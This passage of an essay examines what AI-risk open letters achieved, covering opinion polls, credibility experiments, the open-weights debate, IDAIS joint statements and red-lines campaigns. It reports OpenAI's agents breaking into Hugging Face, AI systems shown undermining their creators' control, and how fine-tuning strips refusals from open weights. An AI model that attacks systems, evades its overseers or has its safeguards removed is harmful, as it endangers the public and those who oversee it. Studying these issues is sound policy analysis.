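The public seems to be more pessimistic than the researchers. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The researchers typically answered 10% or lower, which would hardly count as "likely". The letters may not explain the public's pessimism, since 55% of Grace's respondents attributed people's worries about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

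Americans also tend to agree with the CAIS sentence. Besides the survey in which 59% agreed, there was a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% did, cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules for AI, commissioned that poll. In 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. People often agree with a serious-sounding statement when nobody offers them an alternative, so figures like 70% probably overstate how firmly they hold the view.

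Support for a pause is lower when pollsters present both sides. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the polling company Public First asked over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries whether AI was already advanced enough and development should pause to reduce risks, or should continue because of the large benefits. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45.1% to 50.8% favoured a pause across the countries, and 30.6% to 39.8% favoured continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up another poll that month as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

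A more specific proposal polled better. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set rules, and to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against. The bill gives a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it, which may explain some of the difference. Advocates also tend to publish polls that favour their position, and FLI commissioned one to support its superintelligence campaign in 2025.

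A poll taken once cannot separate the effect of a letter from the effects of everything else respondents have seen. Three years of scientists' warnings may have contributed to these numbers, and Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*, reports that the public regards researchers' warnings as genuine. But by September 2026 people had also used the models themselves and read about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face.

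### Experiments on trust and attention

Experiments can separate these causes because researchers randomly assign the messages people see. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from a plain research finding to support for a particular policy. Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

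This is mostly good news for AI researchers, because asking for action doesn't automatically damage their credibility, and even a specific request can be safe. But some policies are riskier than others, and we can't tell from the experiment whether readers would react to a call for a six-month pause more as they did to carbon limits or to nuclear power. Kotcher's readers also saw only one scientist, with no advocacy group behind him.

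Taking sides in party politics seems to be more dangerous to scientists' credibility. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, told a random half of more than 4,000 Americans about it. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't, and were less willing to read its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

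Organisers of AI letters have so far avoided this problem because they ask people to support a warning or a policy, not a candidate. Concern about AI also crosses party lines in the United States. According to Common Dreams, 63% of Republicans supported the pause bill, though two progressive politicians had proposed it. In the six-country poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, Irtafax reports. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, signing a letter will look more like endorsing a candidate, and Zhang's result will be a better guide than Kotcher's.

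In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments with 10,800 participants in total to test the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is strong evidence against the charge as it applies to public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about ministers and journalists, who have to choose which meeting to hold or which story to run.

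Kestin and Soares studied a more intensive kind of persuasion. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from the physicist Greg Kestin, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

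Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%. Afterwards the median was 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 attendees did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Newcomers changed their views most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject becoming more worried and none becoming less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, none became more worried and two became less worried.

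The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, there was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. With those caveats, an hour of argument shifted the views of about a third of a friendly audience, and a list of names is likely to have less effect on a reader who only glances at it.

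None of this work measures the effect of an AI letter. A simple experiment would do so by showing the CAIS sentence to one group with no names, to a second with Hinton's and Bengio's names, and to a third with the names of the company chiefs. Comparing how far each group believed the sentence would show what the signatures add. No such experiment is known to have been published, though one would cost far less than organising a letter.

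The effect on the press is almost as uncertain. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed almost 6,000 news articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage increased about tenfold, and journalists linked AI more often with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders. That period includes the pause letter but ends just as the CAIS statement came out. The letter probably contributed to the change in tone, but so did ChatGPT, and the study wasn't designed to separate their effects.

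### Whether the organisers' money taints the names

FLI and CAIS have relied on a few wealthy donors, some of them with stakes in AI companies. Critics say such funding undermines the lists. If the same few donors pay for the organisers, for grants to researchers and for studies of what researchers think, views that seem independent may not be, just as when one persuasive colleague has influenced several signatories.

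The surveys also have some ties to this network. Grace and colleagues thank Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of FLI and Dan Hendrycks of CAIS for unspecified help with their research. A Cambridge fellowship in AI safety paid for Field's study, and its fellows supplied most of the safety researchers in his sample.

The main reply is that paying for a press office does not change what a professor believes. Hinton's reasons for worrying are public, and anyone can judge them without knowing who paid for the website. The donors also don't appear to have shaped the survey results. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, mostly reused questions from earlier rounds, and reported that more researchers wanted faster progress than slower. FLI is unlikely to have wanted that result, since it had called for a pause six months earlier.

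Funding makes the total number of signatures weaker evidence. In the imaginary field of 10,000, an organiser who can afford to contact twice as many sympathetic researchers might collect 1,000 names where a poorer one collects 500, without anyone having changed their mind. Funding is therefore a stronger reason to discount the length of a list than to discount any name on it, unless that signatory depends on the organiser for grants. The same test applies to people on the other side, such as Yann LeCun, whose employer at the time, Meta, had far more at stake in the argument than any CAIS donor. Organisers could settle part of the question by stating beside each letter who paid for it and which signatories they fund.

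## Researchers' statements in defence of open AI development

In 2023 Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama language models, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, became the best-known researcher to sign texts defending that practice. Between March 2023 and July 2026, a data non-profit, a professional body, the maker of the Firefox browser, a venture capital firm and a chip maker all organised counter-statements (public texts opposing a risk-focused letter or the policy it favours).

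### What the signatories wanted to keep open

"Open" has several meanings in these texts. Published research means papers that anyone can read. Open-source code has a licence that lets anyone use and change it. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, so people can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some signatories also wanted developers to publish their training data, since the weights alone don't show what a model learned from.

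Few critics of open development objected to publishing papers or ordinary code. The dispute was about releasing the weights of the most capable models, and the central issue is what a developer can still do after releasing them.

| Situation | Model hosted by a company | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider wants to study the weights | Needs the company's permission | Can download them |
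| Someone finds a dangerous fault | The company can repair or withdraw the model | Old copies stay in use |
| A user plans a crime | The company may notice and close the account | The developer cannot see it |
| The company raises its prices or closes | Users pay more or lose the model | Users keep their copies |

### Why they thought openness was safer

Researchers who defend open AI development argue first that it allows outside scrutiny. A researcher who queries a hosted model sees only its answers, and the company may change the model before anyone can repeat her test. With the weights, she can rerun the same version, examine its internal workings and test a repair. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology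 safer, not more dangerous".

Defenders of open models often cite the history of open-source software, but the comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code line by line, whereas weights are billions of numbers whose combined effect even the developers cannot fully explain. When someone finds a security flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and most users install it. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but a criminal will keep the old one.

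They also argued that concentrating AI in a few companies is dangerous in itself. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) warned that universities, government agencies and whole countries were coming to depend on a few unaccountable corporations. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement by companies, added that a handful of closed models would be "single points of failure", since attackers can breach a closed model and outsiders may never learn that it has failed. People who expect superintelligence have even more reason to worry about who controls it, but also more reason to worry about giving it to everyone, so this argument alone cannot settle whether AI should be developed openly.

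Finally, they expected restrictions to help the largest firms, a worry critics also had about licences for AI developers. A university group that cannot pay for tests and paperwork will stop publishing models. An open developer also cannot meet some duties however much it spends, such as monitoring what strangers do with their copies. This is a strong objection to treating all models alike, but a weaker one to rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power, because anyone who can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it.

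### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument against open release is that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals, and what it learns is stored in the same weights as everything else. Anyone with those weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples in which it complies until it stops refusing. When Meta joined the White House commitments in July 2023, Fortune (2023) called this "the fundamental problem with open-source A.I." because nobody could stop users from removing whatever protections Meta had put in. A company that hosts its model can also filter requests outside the model, but someone who downloads the model can run it without those filters.

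The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, noted in 2024 that fine-tuning needed less and less computing power. It listed false sexual images of real people and mass disinformation among the harms that unmonitored open models could make easier. In their July 2026 letter defending open models, Nvidia and its co-signatories acknowledged that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

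They disagreed about what conclusion to draw. The companies argued that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need equally good models. They had a recent example. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, its staff had to use a Chinese open model to defend it because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This is good evidence that blanket restrictions on closed models can hurt the victims of an attack, but weaker evidence that everyone needs access to model weights, since a closed developer could have given a verified defender fuller access.

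Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the balance may differ from one field to another. He feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. The companies wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for proof does little harm when a model can do little damage, and it avoids a lot of pointless testing. But if a model could help start a pandemic, the proof might come after millions of people had the weights, so Amodei's position seems stronger in that case.

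### A public laboratory instead of a pause

LAION, the German non-profit that publishes open training data, launched its petition on 29 March 2023, one day after the pause letter. Christoph Schuhmann, Huu Nguyen and two colleagues wrote it with the LAION community. They called slowing AI research an "understandable but untenable approach", arguing that companies and governments would continue in secret and public researchers could no longer check their work.

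LAION petitioned the EU, the US, Britain, Canada and Australia to fund an international supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The centre would have at least 100,000 of the specialised chips used to train AI, and would train open-source models. Machine-learning and supercomputing researchers would run it, and elected institutions would oversee it. High-risk work would take place in laboratories with graded security levels like those used in biology. So LAION did not want everything done in the open, and its plan for dangerous experiments resembled the rules that followed Berg's letter. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presented the petition as an alternative to a moratorium.

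The petition gathered 3,627 signatures, while the pause letter had more than 27,000 by early May. According to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the organisers never submitted it to the governments it addressed.

LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, written while the Parliament was drafting its rules for foundation models, had better-placed supporters. It asked lawmakers to exempt open-source models "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed services, to match requirements to each model's actual risk, and to build public computing facilities. It did not oppose regulation as such. The 27 named supporters were mostly professors, including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented a design widely used in earlier language systems, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A European network of AI researchers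 and a German trade association with more than 400 member companies also signed. Researchers and companies both stood to gain from the exemption, and the professors had an obvious reason to want models they could study.

### Denying an existential threat

The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, began inviting signatures for a three-sentence letter on 7 June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, and publicised the letter in July. The signatories declare that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They recommend professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and well-funded regulation, so that "Coded in Britain" comes to stand for ethical AI. They do not mention open models.

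BCS said it wanted to counter "AI doom". Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI. BCS had also said that the proposed pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors. The signatories gave no reasons for ruling out an existential threat. Their claim was stronger than the CAIS signatories' claim, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% could sign the CAIS statement but could hardly declare that no threat exists.

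By 14 July 1,374 people had signed. BCS's *The future of AI* lists a selection of them, including some AI specialists, such as Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. It also lists officers of BCS's own groups, the head of an education charity, someone at a bank and the chairman of an engineering company. The BBC called all the signatories experts in its headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. BCS also stood to gain from the request for professional standards, because it awards professional qualifications in computing. Much as FLI and CAIS had done, it used experts' names to support its own campaign, but its list of AI researchers was weaker than theirs.

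### LeCun, Ng and the autumn of 2023

In their April conversation, LeCun and Andrew Ng had mostly argued that a pause would hold back useful research. By autumn they were attacking the motives of the companies that warned of extinction. LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few firms in control of AI. Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Both men signed the Mozilla statement in October, shortly before the Bletchley summit.

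Its signatories wrote that openness, transparency and broad access needed to be "a global priority", the phrase the CAIS signatories had used about the risk of extinction. They asked for investment in approaches "from open source to open science" that would support independent research, help regulators monitor large systems and make it easier for new developers to start. They called it naive, or worse, to think that tight proprietary control was the "only path" to safety, though hardly anyone had claimed this. The signatories admitted that they disagreed about releasing powerful models, and the text is mild enough to accommodate their different views.

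This breadth brought in people who rarely side with technology companies. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, known for research on bias in commercial AI, signed, as did Arvind Narayanan and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed. Of the first 82 names on the page, eight are affiliated with Mozilla or its investment fund, and another eight worked for Meta, Hugging Face, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The total number of signatories has reached 1,821. Companies benefited from signing alongside their critics, but those critics had their own reasons to sign, having asked for outside access to models for years.

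Bruce Schneier also signed. He had earlier signed the CAIS statement, though he did not expect AI to cause extinction. Signing both was consistent because neither statement specifies which model weights developers should keep private.

Andreessen Horowitz organised the next letter itself, an appeal to President Biden from academics, investors and heads of start-ups. The firm published it on 3 November, four days after he signed his executive order on AI (*The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2024). The signatories included LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. According to *Open Source AI* by McNamara (2023), a software engineer who says he signed, they objected that the order's broad definitions could restrict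 open-source AI and asked the administration to keep talking to them. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, thought that reporting to the government would make new tools harder and more expensive to develop. He and Ng also worried about the effect on open-source developers.

One passage in the signatories' statement to Biden was false. Advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, because nobody can follow how they reach their conclusions. The signatories said that recent advances had "resolved" this problem and so guaranteed the integrity of open models. If true, this would have fixed the weak point in the comparison with software. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that Casado, who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later admitted it was false, and that Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the text. The website belongs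 to campaigners who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they have a strong motive to publicise the mistake. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all acknowledged that researchers do not understand today's models well.

The Biden letter is the clearest case of scientists lending their standing to a commercial organiser. The claim that the black-box problem is solved carries far more authority from a Turing Award winner than from an investor. Researchers had similarly signed FLI's text in March without agreeing with all of it, but their disagreements were mostly with a policy request or a forecast, whereas LeCun and Carmack put their names to a factual error in their own field. LeCun's employer and several of the start-ups also had products at stake. This does not make them wrong about open research, but their signatures were not given against their own interest.

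### What became of the rules on open models

The EU's final AI Act exempts open models from some requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. It must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risks.

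That is close to what LAION's signatories had asked for, with lighter duties for low-risk open models and stricter ones for the most dangerous. The Parliament's version of June 2023 did not yet provide this, since it exempted open-source components but not foundation models. Others were asking for the same thing. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness* (2024) mentions a year of work with partners on open source in the Act, and late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for looser rules on foundation models generally. LAION's letter plausibly helped, but governments with national companies to protect probably had more influence.

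In the United States, Biden's order told NTIA to hold a consultation on open weights, so the letter that followed four days later cannot have caused the consultation. Both defenders and critics of the order used the consultation. Axios (2024) reported that by February 2024 start-ups, investors and academics were lobbying in Washington against the influence of closed developers, and that many saw Altman's proposal for licences as a threat to open source. On 25 March a coalition of non-profits and academics sent the letter published as Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024). The contacts were Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Jennifer Hodges of Mozilla. The copy in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* shows that the coalition wanted to involve agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, as well as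 those responsible for national security.

In July 2024, NTIA reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. The coalition had taken part in the consultation for the report, which gave it a more direct route to influence than any of the letters to Biden or the EU had. But NTIA might well have reached the same conclusion without the coalition, because the models available in 2024 had caused few documented disasters.

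The defenders' greatest success came with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release their weights. In *The State of American AI Policy*, the investors Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and said that the plan put open source at its centre. They named China's rapid progress as one of the reasons, which explains the shift more convincingly than any letter does. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model in January 2025, and a new US administration had taken office. The scientists of 2023 had supplied arguments that the new government could use, but there is no sign that it chose its policy because of them.

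### The companies' letter of July 2026

A year later, the same administration alarmed the companies. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose performance approached that of the best American systems. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of cloning a US model, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea* (2026), and officials considered sanctions and restrictions on Chinese models.

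On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter from 25 companies and other organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and fund shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the technique.

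No individual scientist signed the letter. The launch signatories were companies, investors and groups such as the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. They included Andreessen Horowitz, Mistral and Replit, which were all involved in the Biden letter. James (2026) observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and businesses that run open models on their own computers need many chips.

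OpenAI and Google then joined over the weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 organisations, including Amazon. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter did not require anyone to release weights, just as the CAIS statement had not required anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the two companies' support was genuine.

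Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people accused it of protecting its closed-model business, and Amodei answered that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The safety tests he wants would place some burden on open developers, and stopping industrial-scale distillation, as he urges, would protect Anthropic's products. But the tests would apply to Anthropic too, and if it had only wanted goodwill in Washington and Silicon Valley, signing would have been easier.

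Four days after the companies' letter, employees of frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and Mediapool reports that Meta AI's chief scientist also signed. Both men's employers had just signed the open-weights letter. Supporting open weights is compatible with wanting to slow the most advanced research as long as open-weight models lag behind the ones that worry the researchers, but Kimi K3 had made that gap look small.

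## Joint statements by Western and Chinese scientists, and the call for red lines

The Chinese model Kimi K3 was a sign that Chinese developers were close behind American companies, so a slowdown by American companies alone might not achieve much. Since October 2023, senior Western and Chinese scientists have met five times to write joint statements on AI safety. In September 2025, many of them signed a call for governments to agree on "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for.

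### How the International Dialogues on AI Safety work

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, a Turing Award winner, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The non-profit Safe AI Forum supports the meetings and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

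The organisers invite at most a few dozen people, who meet for two to four days, agree on a statement and sign it. At the latest meeting, in London in April 2026, the participants drafted and signed their text over three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The method resembles "track II" diplomacy, in which people from rival countries talk without representing their governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research about such talks to advise organisers of AI safety meetings. Fynn Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum.

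People invited to sign the pause letter could only accept or refuse a finished text. Participants at an IDAIS meeting can ask for changes before signing, so their signatures are better evidence that they accept the wording. But there are very few signatures, 19 at the first meeting and 32 in Shanghai in 2025, and they include the organisers' own staff. They show that certain influential people can agree, but not what their fields think. Participants also have a reason to leave out anything one side could not sign. For example, the first three statements do not mention American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

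The participants publish each statement in English and Chinese, and the versions don't always match. In the 2023 English text, the signatories believe AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but in the Chinese text they believe it will. In the 2026 English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences are probably translation errors.

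### From Ditchley to London

| Meeting | Chinese signatories include | Where the statement went next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Published the day before the Bletchley summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Fu Ying (former diplomat), Zhang Peng (chief executive of Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Senior Chinese officials and company heads |
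| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Policymakers who joined the meeting |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wei Kai (a state research academy), Zhu Yibo (Stepfun) | Senior Chinese officials and company executives |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | No briefing reported |

The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, "including all copies", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Nobody could shut down every copy of a model whose weights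 were already public. The signatories did not say where the lines should be.

In Beijing they did. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence"
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
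- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

These red lines are much more specific than the 2023 letters, but words like "unduly" and "serious" are open to interpretation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a regulator applying the fourth line would have had to judge whether the damage was serious enough. The first line would allow a company to use its models to build better ones if people approved and helped. The signatories knew they needed more precise definitions, and asked for tests to be ready before any system came close to a line. They also wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe, and wanted countries with inadequate rules to lose access to global markets.

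Zhang Peng's signature stands out because he ran a company that trains large language models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement when the scientists presented it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, a research group that helped organise the dialogues. Officials commit themselves to little by expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting.

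The Venice participants also discussed who would enforce such lines. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed, asked "who are you going to call?" if someone finds a model that is starting to improve itself, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each country set up a safety authority and that an international body coordinate them. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design was safe. The statement also calls for research on ways for one country to check another's claims, such as audits or mechanisms built into AI chips.

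The scientists asked states to cooperate on AI safety and to keep that work separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The proposal is attractive, but safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful to an army.

The signatories of the July 2025 Shanghai statement said that some existing AI systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so this is not an outsider's assessment. The signatories asked for safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The list of signatories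 in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the Chinese government and helps set technical standards.

The London statement of 2026 is mainly about people misusing AI. The signatories predicted that groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and expected biological misuse to follow. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for testing before release and, where necessary, delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It singles out open-weight models because nobody can recall them. Washington and Beijing can probably discuss terrorists with cyberweapons more easily than loss of control, since both governments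 oppose such terrorists and neither has to believe in superintelligence to see the threat. But delaying releases would affect Chinese companies directly, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 three months after the statement.

Scientists from both sides also work together on research plans. Singapore organised an exchange in May 2026 to encourage investment in safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute, among others.

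### What the Chinese signatures are worth

The Chinese signatories make it harder to argue that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI. Several also have access to people in power. Around the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton met a vice minister of science. According to Concordia AI, the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed.

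China's leaders have since used similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying in July 2026 that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The chair's statement from that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control. The scientists may have contributed, since the timing fits and they had spoken to officials, but no published document says so. By MIRI's account, China had been signalling interest in global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs.

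The statements' influence at the UN is clearer but smaller. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements. The dialogues seem to have had much less reach in the United States. None of the five meetings took place there, and the organisers' accounts describe briefings for Chinese officials but none specifically for American ones.

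### The same appeal as a journal paper

On 20 May 2024, a day before an AI summit in Seoul, the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were among its 25 authors. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Like the Ditchley and Beijing signatories, they wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, and they counted work on ethical use toward that share. They also asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and to be ready to license developers or halt development.

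The paper was a policy appeal, much like the letters, but publishing it in a peer-reviewed journal had several advantages. Authors are responsible for the whole text, so none of them could easily say afterwards that they had read it differently, as Bruce Schneier did about the CAIS statement. Readers can check the evidence through the references. Reviewers can also demand corrections before publication, and would probably have caught the Biden letter's claim that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

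But reviewers can check whether 1% to 3% is a reasonable estimate much more easily than whether a third is the right amount to spend. The paper appeared in the journal's Policy Forum, a section for arguments about policy, and a reader who sees only the name *Science* might mistake the paper's recommendations for research findings. Publication was also slow, coming seven months after a first version appeared online in October 2023.

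### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026", and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then.

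More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The list has since grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations. It is shorter than the pause letter's because the organisers accept only people and groups "of significant standing or achievement". Most of the laureates are not AI experts. Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won their prizes for work on neural networks, but Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu are economists, and Jennifer Doudna helped invent a gene-editing method. Their signatures show that concern has spread beyond computer science, but are little evidence of what AI will be able to do.

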